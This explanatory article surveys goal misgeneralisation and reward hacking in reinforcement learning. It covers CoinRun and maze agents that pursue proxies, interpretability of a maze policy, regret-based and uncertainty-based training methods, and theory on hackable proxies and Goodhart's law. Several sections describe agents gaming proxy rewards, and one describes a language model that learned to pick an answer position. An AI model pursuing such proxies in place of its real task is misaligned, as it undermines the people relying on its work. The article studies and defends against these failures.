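Checking a language model's answers stops it from earning full reward by answering 0 to everything, but an agent can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the experiments below, a simulator rewarded the agents only for real success, but they learned to do something else that happened to succeed in nearly all of their training levels.

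*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### A coin, a piece of cheese and too many keys

The researchers modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates many different levels. Each agent saw only the screen and trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

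| Task | Rewarded event | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere accessible | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
| Cheese maze | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Line maze | Reaching a yellow line | Line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89%) |
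| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent must get past monsters and obstacles to reach the coin. The original game, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), already had the coin at the far right of every level, so only the test levels needed changing. The agent still dodged the monsters in those levels.

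The agent's success rate alone would have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%.

In the keys and chests game, the sensible habit of collecting keys can turn into a proxy. With 5 keys and 10 chests, every key opens another chest, so collecting keys is most of the task. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless and fetching them delays the reward. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

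When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

### A proxy in the policy

The flaw in the television maze is visible in the reward formula, which rewards prediction errors whatever their cause. The CoinRun reward has no such flaw. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every training level, so neither the formula nor the training score shows which goal the agent has learned. The two goals lead to different behavior once the coin is moved.

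The two failures also produce different reward records. An agent watching television keeps collecting its bonus, while a CoinRun agent that skips the coin waits at the end until time runs out and earns zero, as the *coinrun videos* show. A designer who still measures the reward after deployment would notice the zero, but a robot outside the laboratory may have no simulator to measure its reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, between goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and still uses the coin agent to illustrate the second.

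Low reward could also mean that the agent has become incompetent. To distinguish incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues ask whether pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does. In a small grid test, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that their definition requires low reward without formally defining "low".

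A person can sometimes find the proxy an agent has learned before the environment changes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. This failure is closer to incompetence than to skilled pursuit of another goal, but it was predictable from the tree. Most policies are large neural networks, which nobody can read this way.

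PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy, and in CoinRun the two learned different proxies. The value estimate was highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, it kept moving right, even though its value estimate had peaked just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to favor being next to the wall. A designer who later used this estimate as a reward would be rewarding the agent for being next to a wall, even though the estimate came entirely from verified success.

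### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the original maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region.

The researchers first looked at about 5,000 test mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply swapped one goal for another. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the walking distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

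The researchers then looked at the network's *channels*, grids of numbers that each respond to some feature at different places in the image. At a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. To test what these channels did, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

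Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer was often enough to send the agent to a square the researchers had chosen. This worked best for squares near the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the corner's pull on the agent, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull.

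Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the agent's representation of its goal. The experiments equally support a more modest interpretation, that the channels record where the cheese is and other parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there. Either way, the agent has information about the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner anyway. A later study with several targets, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that the network selected among them by suppressing or releasing whole regions of the map, and had no specialised channel for each target.

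The CoinRun agent may not register the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when an expert should take over. Given the screen as input, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never otherwise. Given only the agent's internal features, it called less often with a coin visible (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), which suggests that those features contain little information about the coin. One possible reason the two agents differ is that the maze agent had to look for cheese within a region, whereas the coin was always beside the end wall.

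The same study tested whether the agent's uncertainty could expose the wrong goal. The agent asked for help whenever it was unsure of its next action. This raised its score, but it rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

### What decides which proxy an agent learns

Several groups have reproduced the failure, but the proxy an agent learns varies more than the first experiments suggested. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line seemed to rely more on colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of that maze. Most of them also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture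 of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by detecting only one of the two. Agents that relied on green would then follow the green line, which looks like a preference for shape. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and its training levels, could change the preference.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

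Their model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to get an object's value. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all features are equally easy to learn and all weights start at zero:

1. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each.
2. Training then switches to a red ring, whose value is already 1 because it is red. The missing 1 is shared equally, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "ring" to only 0.5.
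3. "Cross" is still 1, so the red cross is worth 2.5 and the red ring 2.

The agent now prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on, although it reaches the ring reliably when the ring is the only object. The full model also accounts for features that are easier to learn or easily confused, and it uses 57 adjustable parameters to fit 298 agents. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

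### Did the agents have any evidence?

The coin agent arguably made no mistake, because the coin was at the end of every training level and nothing it saw showed which of the two the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues accept that the reward is underspecified in CoinRun and the mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent with the wrong one. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in a language model, which pursued the position of the answer after training on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A.

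The objection holds for the coin, which was at the end of every level in training, but not for every case. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, going to the corner no longer guaranteed success, yet agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The keys and chests task had no perfect proxy in training either.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests maze and varied the share of training levels where the proxy and the real goal conflict. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until these levels made up about 10% of training. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, agents stopped pursuing the proxy when the share was only 1%.

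Their explanation is that following the proxy everywhere can lower the average return only slightly. If the best possible return in any level is 1 and the proxy fails completely in 1% of levels, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore end with that policy, even though the agent had evidence from those levels that the proxy was wrong.

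### Looking for the levels where the agent fails

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. If the cheese is far from the corner, the best return might be 0.9 and the agent's 0, for a regret of 0.9. In a typical level, the regret might be 0.02. An automatic level designer that selects for high regret will therefore keep producing levels with the cheese far from the corner until the agent goes to the cheese.

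The researchers prove that this works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any later mix of levels.

All the regret-based methods tested solved the cheese maze when 1% of levels separated the proxy from the goal, while ordinary training failed at that share. The most flexible method also edits existing levels to make new ones. With exact regret, this method succeeded in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 separated the proxy from the goal.

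But calculating exact regret requires a program that solves every level. Without one, the method treats the agent's highest return so far in a level as the highest possible. In keys and chests, an agent that wastes its time on keys rarely achieves a high return by chance, so its estimated regret is small and the level designer passes over the levels the agent most needs. The level-editing method did worse than ordinary training there. Even exact regret helps only if the designer can generate levels where the proxy fails and the reward is still correct.

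## Designs that keep verified success as the reward

A level designer that selects for regret uses an estimate to decide what the agent practises, but the simulator still determines the agent's reward. Designers can likewise use uncertainty to pick practice goals or decide which rewards to check. A wrong estimate then wastes practice or labels, but the agent cannot receive that estimate as reward. Designers who do reward exploration can limit the size of that reward, although the limit has to be tight enough to work.

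### Practice goals at the edge of the agent's ability

An agent that has to learn many goals gains little from attempting those it has mastered or those far beyond it. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, look for the goals in between with three value networks, which train separately from the policy. Their method, value disagreement sampling (VDS), runs as follows:

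1. It draws a set of candidate goals at random.
2. Each network estimates the return that the current policy would earn for each candidate.
3. VDS calculates the standard deviation δ(g) of the three estimates for each goal g.
4. It picks one goal, with probability δ(g) divided by the sum of δ over all candidates.
5. The agent attempts that goal. Each step earns 0 if the agent is close enough to the goal and −1 otherwise.
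6. The policy and the three networks train on the stored steps, each network on its own random batches.

Suppose that an attempt lasts 50 steps, there is no discounting, and the candidates are three places in a maze:

| Goal | Three estimates of the return | Standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next room | −4, −5, −6 | 1 | 10% |
| Two rooms away | −20, −28, −36 | 8 | 80% |
| Far corner | −48, −49, −50 | 1 | 10% |

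The networks give similarly high estimates for the next room and similarly low ones for the far corner, so the agent mostly practises the middle goal. Once it has mastered that goal, the estimates for it might be −24, −25 and −26, while a few lucky arrivals at the far corner might have spread the estimates there to −35, −41 and −47. The agent then picks the far corner with probability 75% and each of the other two goals with probability 12.5%.

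The return doesn't depend on how much the networks disagree. The agent loses 1 for every step it spends away from the goal, and the policy doesn't choose its own goals, so it gains nothing by keeping the networks uncertain. If the networks kept disagreeing about a sealed room, the agent would waste attempts trying to reach it and receive a return of −50 each time.

Zhang and colleagues tested VDS on 18 tasks: four with a robot arm, nine with a robot hand, three simple mazes and two navigation tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. On every task, the policy learned with hindsight experience replay (HER). On most of the arm, hand and maze tasks, VDS needed fewer attempts to learn than HER with random goals, though random goals were competitive on some. It also needed fewer attempts on most of these tasks than three methods that choose goals by learning progress or a similar measure. On the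 four-legged robot's tasks, both VDS and HER with random goals learned faster than GoalGAN, which trains a generator to propose goals of medium difficulty. The researchers measured success on randomly chosen goals, so an agent could not score well by mastering only the goals it had practised.

The method doesn't need a precise measure of uncertainty. Ten networks did no better than three in the maze test. Squaring the standard deviation also made little difference, though it would raise the middle goal's probability in the example from 80% to 97%.

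### Spending a few true rewards where they matter

Sometimes recordings are plentiful and rewards are expensive, for instance because a person has to judge each step. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start with a fixed set of recorded steps that have no rewards and can request the true reward for only a few. Their method, SURE, makes the requests one at a time:

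1. It fits a reward model to the true rewards received so far and uses the model to fill in all the others.
2. It trains a policy and a value estimate on the recordings.
3. It treats the recorded steps with the highest values as temporary targets, and estimates how much the policy would visit places like them after each unlabelled step.
4. It requests the true reward for the step with the highest score, then starts again.

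The score is

score = ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about the step, and ρ combines how well the step leads to the targets with how common such steps are in the recordings. Blending the two prevents a mistaken value estimate from determining all the requests.

In the simplest case, where each place has its own separate feature and the model uses a standard amount of regularisation, σ² is 1/(1 + n) after n true rewards from that place. Three places might then score as follows:

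| Place | True rewards so far | σ² | ρ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Doorway on the way to the goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Well-studied corridor to the goal | 19 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

SURE selects the doorway, whereas uncertainty alone would select the dead end and reachability alone would select the corridor. A theorem supports combining the two for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. One part of the bound depends only on the recordings, so new labels can't change it. The other part depends on reward uncertainty in the places the best policy would visit. Nobody knows those places in advance, so SURE guesses them from the current value estimate.

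In three of the test domains, these percentages of recorded states needed a true reward before the policy reached 95% of the return achieved with every reward known:

| How the method chose states | Medium maze | Large maze | Simulated running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Telling the best candidate policies apart | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
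| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| At random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

The medium maze has two million recorded steps, so 0.20% is about 4,000 labels and 2.25% is about 45,000. Choosing by uncertainty alone was only slightly better than choosing at random in the mazes, where much of the model's uncertainty was irrelevant to the goal. SURE's advantage also depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach 80% of the full return in the running task, it needed labels for 0.30% of the states, and random choice needed 0.36%.

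The maze policies still learned almost entirely from estimated rewards, because more than 99% of the states never received a true one. Two features limit the damage from errors. A place the model overrates becomes a target, so SURE is more likely to request true rewards there. The model also subtracts a multiple of σ from each predicted reward. ExPLORe, the optimistic relabelling method, adds an uncertainty bonus instead, but SURE's agent learns only from recordings and can't visit a place to check its reward.

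### Lowering a reward that nobody has checked

Other 2026 methods have no true rewards to request. They similarly reduce the reward where it is most likely to be wrong, but they don't verify success.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn random network distillation (RND) around, so that a high prediction error lowers a reward. They apply this to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the winner is more and more often a strange answer that the reward model overrates, much as a route planner finds the few false shortcuts on its map. The researchers train a small network to copy the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then score each candidate by

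cautious score = predicted reward − λ × copying error

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked the selected answers against the correct ones. With 512 candidates per problem, accuracy was 71.5% under the reward model alone and 81.1% with the penalty. A separate comparison varied the weight of the penalty:

| Weight on caution | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
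|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (caution only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Ignoring the reward model lowered accuracy by about a point here, since it also discarded the model's information about answer quality. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model was so misleading that caution alone did best. Accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination and 22.1% with caution alone. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how good the reward is, which a designer can find out only by checking some answers.

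The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 got the sum wrong and lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. An ordinary-looking mistake in the right format would probably not have been penalised much. The choice of features also matters. With a random target network, as in RND, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

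Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies the idea to an agent in a grid. The agent chooses the action with the highest

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average of five value estimates, σ_m is their spread and σ_h is the spread among three simulated human raters. α and β, both 0.5, weight the two kinds of disagreement, and λ sets the overall strength of the discount. Suppose that λ is 2. A trap with μ = 8, σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 3 scores 8/5 = 1.6. A goal with μ = 6 and both spreads at 0.5 scores 6/2 = 3, so the agent heads for the goal even though its average estimate favours the trap.

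In a six-by-six grid, the agent saw a reward of +4 for a harmful trap and +10 for the goal. By the end of training, ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the agent that used the discount hardly visited it. An agent that measured uncertainty without acting on it still made 13.5 visits. Discounting only by disagreement among the value estimates left 4 visits, and discounting only by disagreement among the raters left 9. The raters' disagreement was useful here because Singha built it into the test by having one of the three raters give the trap erratic rewards and another find it mildly appealing. If all three had made the same mistake, their measured disagreement, σ_h, would have been close to zero.

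This agent's caution slowed its learning and weakened its performance on the task. It avoided the trap from about episode 200 but settled on the goal only around episode 400 of 500. Its true return at the end was −4.0, far better than the −19.8 of ordinary Q-learning but still negative, and the paper does not explain why. On a ten-by-ten grid, it visited the trap 274 times in the last 100 episodes and earned an average observed reward of 1.23. If each visit gave +4, the trap alone contributed about 11 per episode, and everything else must have come to about −10. That total is unlikely for an agent that regularly collected +10 at the goal. A low count of trap visits is therefore poor evidence that the agent was completing its task.

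Some of Singha's figures appear inconsistent. The paper defines the gap between observed and true return as their absolute difference, which is 13.1 for returns of 9.1 and −4.0, but it reports a gap of 3.2. For the ten-by-ten grid, one table gives 141 trap visits for the ordinary agent and another gives 4,289.5, though the discounted agent's relative reduction is about 93% in both.

The formula also fails for negative values. Dividing −10 by 5 gives −2, so an uncertain action with a negative estimate would score higher than a certain one with the same estimate. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when μ is positive. The formula would therefore reward uncertainty in a maze that gives a reward of −1 per step until arrival, as many of the earlier mazes do.

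### An exploration reward that fades too slowly

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained an agent to find an object, such as a chair, in a house it had never seen. To succeed, the agent has to stop within a metre of the object, at a spot from which the object can be seen, within 500 steps. It earns 2.5 for success and loses 0.0001 per step. It also earns an exploration reward

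r = 0.25 × 0.995ᵗ / v

where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode and v is the number of steps the agent has spent in its current cell, a cube 2.5 metres wide. The simulator's coordinates determine this reward, so the agent's own models can't inflate it. It also fades in two ways, with time and with each further step in the same cell.

The agents nevertheless tended to wander around a goal for some time before stopping at it. The size of the exploration reward may explain this. If an agent enters a new cell every ten steps, it receives about 0.72 for the first cell and about 14 over a full episode, more than five times the reward for success. An agent next to the chair at step 100 can explore for another hundred steps, earn about 3.5, and still collect the 2.5 for success if it gets back in time. The delay adds 0.01 in step penalties. Even with a discount factor of 0.99,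 the extra exploration is worth about 2.4, while delaying success reduces its value by about 1.6.

On the benchmark's test houses, this agent succeeded in 24.5% of attempts, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier system. Its success weighted by path length (SPL) was 6.4%. Under SPL, a failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path. In successful attempts, the shortest path therefore averaged only 26% (6.4/24.5) of the length of the agent's path.

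To reduce the wandering, Ye and colleagues gave the agent a second policy, which learned only from the success reward while the exploring policy was still in control. The second policy took over for the last fifth of training. The resulting agent's SPL was 8.1%, and its average path efficiency in successful attempts rose to 38%, but its success rate fell to 21.1%. It explored less well, and its most common failure was now giving up early. In the validation houses, the two-policy method had a success rate of 26.6%, compared with 23.1% for continuing to train a single policy on the success reward.

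The agent learned something from the exploration reward that the success reward alone did not preserve. The paper's main comparisons don't vary the size of the bonus or its two fading factors, so they don't show whether a smaller or faster-fading bonus would have kept the benefit with less wandering.

### A cap on discoveries

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroVLN*, set a firm limit on the exploration reward. Their system follows written directions through a simulated building. A general-purpose vision-language model decides where to go and describes the movement in words, and a smaller network carries it out. After each decision, the system earns a weighted sum of four rewards:

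- **Success:** 1 when the simulator confirms that the task is complete
- **First arrival:** 1 the first time the robot enters the goal area, and nothing after that
- **Progress:** the change in D / (D + d), where d is the walking distance to the goal and D is usually that distance at the start
- **Discovery:** the number of newly seen objects that are relevant to the task, up to a fixed total

If c is the number of objects found before a decision, n the number it reveals and N the cap, the discovery reward is

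r = min(N, c + n) − min(N, c)

With a cap of 5, three decisions that reveal 3, 4 and 2 new objects earn 3, 2 and 0. The robot can't earn more by looking at the same objects again or by continuing to search after the fifth. The progress reward, a form of potential-based shaping, is also limited. If D is 10 metres, moving from 10 metres away to 5 earns 0.17, and moving back loses the same amount, so pacing up and down earns nothing.

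A cap alone doesn't guarantee that success earns more reward than failure. One robot could find N objects and enter the goal area but fail to stop there, while another could go straight to the goal and stop there without finding any objects. If their progress rewards are about equal, the second robot earns more only if the weight on success is more than N times the weight on discovery.

The simulator measures all four quantities, so none of them depends on the agent's own confidence. In training, the system makes eight attempts at each task and compares each attempt's total reward with the average of the other seven. On R2R-CE, a standard test of following directions, this training tripled the success rate. NaVILA, an earlier method that the researchers retrained on the same model and the same 34,445 episodes, learned by imitation instead:

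| System on R2R-CE | Success | SPL | SPL divided by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroVLN before reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 8.4% | 0.49 |
| ZeroVLN after reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 29.2% | 0.55 |
| NaVILA | 46.5% | 41.8% | 0.90 |

ZeroVLN reached more goals but took much longer routes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to try alternative paths and recover from blocked ones. The discovery reward may also encourage detours, but it can't be the main cause, because the system's routes were already inefficient before that reward came into use.

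The researchers removed each reward in turn. Without the success reward, the robot still visited the goal area often but completed fewer tasks. Without the first-arrival reward, it reached the goal area much less often. Removing the progress or discovery reward made training weaker or less stable. These comparisons support including a discovery reward, but they don't test its cap. A version with unlimited discovery rewards would show whether the cap prevents the robot from exploring at the expense of its task.

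The way the system assigned credit also affected whether the robot finished its task. When the researchers credited each decision separately, the robot entered the goal area more often, but its success rate fell during training. A decision that led to the goal area earned credit even if the robot then left. The robot completed more tasks when every decision in an attempt received the same credit, based on the attempt's total reward.

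### Failures that always score below success

In *NavDecision*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) build the ranking into the reward. Their model also follows written directions, and most of its early attempts at hard tasks fail. If every failure earned a reward of 0, a robot that stopped one door too soon would get the same reward as one that went the wrong way from the start.

The researchers therefore compare failed attempts with successful ones. A video model, which they freeze, turns the images from each attempt into a list of numbers. They measure the distance from each failure to the nearest success and rescale it so that d is 0 for the closest failure in the group and 1 for the farthest. The reward is

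success: r = 1

failure: r = α × sigmoid(λ(½ − d)), with α between 0 and 1

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a failure can't earn more than α, however much it looks like a success. With α = 0.5 and λ = 4, the closest failure earns 0.44, the farthest earns 0.06, and one halfway between them earns 0.25. Attempts much longer than the successful ones earn 0.

If all eight attempts at a task fail, there is no new success to compare them with. NavDecision therefore stores up to two earlier successes per task, the most efficient one and one that looks different from it. The simulator confirmed these successes, so the failed attempts are compared with verified results, although the similarity score itself is unverified.

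| Training on R2R-CE | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.96% | 39.79% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 56.23% | 47.69% |
| Partial reward for failures, no memory | 62.26% | 52.70% |
| Partial reward with memory | 64.60% | 54.31% |

Reinforcement learning without the partial reward produced about half of the improvement over imitation. The partial reward added six points, and the memory added about two. Every version with the partial reward kept the upper limit on failures, so the paper's main experiments don't show what the limit contributes.

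Scaling down the reward for failed attempts by α may protect less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues normalise the rewards within each group of eight attempts. If they do this as GRPO usually does, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, α has no effect in a group where every attempt fails. Suppose four failures earn 0.4 and four earn 0.1. After normalisation, these rewards become +1 and −1. If α were ten times smaller, the rewards would be 0.04 and 0.01, which also normalise to +1 and −1. In such a group, the policy learns as strongly from similarity as it would from real success, and a robot that stops in a look-alike room could score highest.

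When one attempt in the group succeeds, it ranks above every failure, but training can still reinforce some of the failures. If the success earns 1, four failures earn 0.4 and three earn 0.1, the average is 0.36, so training makes the four better failures slightly more likely. ZeroVLN also subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so a small partial reward has a correspondingly small effect.

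## What the cases share, and how Goodhart's law applies

Limiting the reward for failed attempts is one way to stop a proxy from outweighing the goal. Other researchers have asked more generally when an agent can maximise a proxy without doing worse at the real task. Most of their theorems assume a fixed reward, but many of the rewards in these cases change as the agent learns, so the results apply to some cases better than others.

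### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ for its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

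Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can lower the true return only if some policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. In the television maze, watching the screen is such a policy compared with walking to the goal, once the screen's bonus is large enough.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed cleaning plan.

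That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the two-room proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the whole house on 40% of days and does nothing on the others averages 0.8 under the proxy and 1.2 under the true reward. The attic-only robot scores higher under the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The cleaning example shows the main idea of the proof. Cleaning only the attic earns half of the highest possible proxy return but only a third of the highest true return. A mixture of the best and worst policies that earns between a third and a half of the highest return on both measures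 therefore ranks below attic-only cleaning on the proxy but above it on the true reward.

The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. Most agents in these cases draw their actions from learned probabilities, so the theorem is the relevant result for them.

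*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be. A proxy counts as hackable even if no training run would find the two policies it misranks. The surprise bonus is hackable both in the nine-room maze, where it helped agents, and in the same maze with a television, where it did harm. The definition doesn't explain this difference, which depends on which policies the agent learns in training.

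### How far to push a proxy

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens to the true reward as an agent optimises a proxy harder. They rescaled every return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Then they raised the optimisation pressure from zero, where the agent acts at random, to the maximum, where it follows the best policy for the proxy. They measured the Goodhart effect as how far the true return had fallen from its peak when the pressure reached the maximum.

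They ran this on small grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated problems. In each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. The fall tended to be larger and start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards also had slightly larger falls, while the number of states made no significant difference. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real project.

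Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Two rewards that point in the same direction rank all policies identically. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction from the middle of the solid also raises the true return. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

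A robot with only three things to do is enough to show this. It divides its time among delivering parcels, watching a television and waiting. The true reward is 1 for time spent delivering and 0 for anything else. The proxy pays 0.8 for delivering, 1 for television and 0 for waiting. Training starts from equal shares and always changes the shares in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Delivering | Television | Waiting | Proxy | True reward |
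|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Waiting runs out | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.6, so delivering is 0.2 above average, television 0.4 above and waiting 0.6 below. The shares change in proportion to these differences, so delivering and television both grow at first. Once the robot no longer spends any time waiting, it can watch more television only by delivering less.

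Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for stopping in time. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when

(proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour) / (the same gain with no face in the way) < sin θ

In the example, the true angle is about 71°, and its sine is 0.95. The ratio stays at 1 until no waiting is left, then drops to 0.19. This is below the sine, so training stops at 44% delivering, the best point on the path. The researchers prove that the rule prevents any fall in true reward if θ is large enough, and true reward did not fall in any of their experiments with the rule.

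The rule can also stop an agent that was doing well. Suppose the proxy reward were 1 for delivering and 0.8 for television. The robot would be delivering 56% of the time by the time it no longer waited at all, and further training would take it to 100%. The ratio is again 0.19, but the angle is now 49° and its sine is 0.76, so training stops at 56%. The rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have fallen with further training. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

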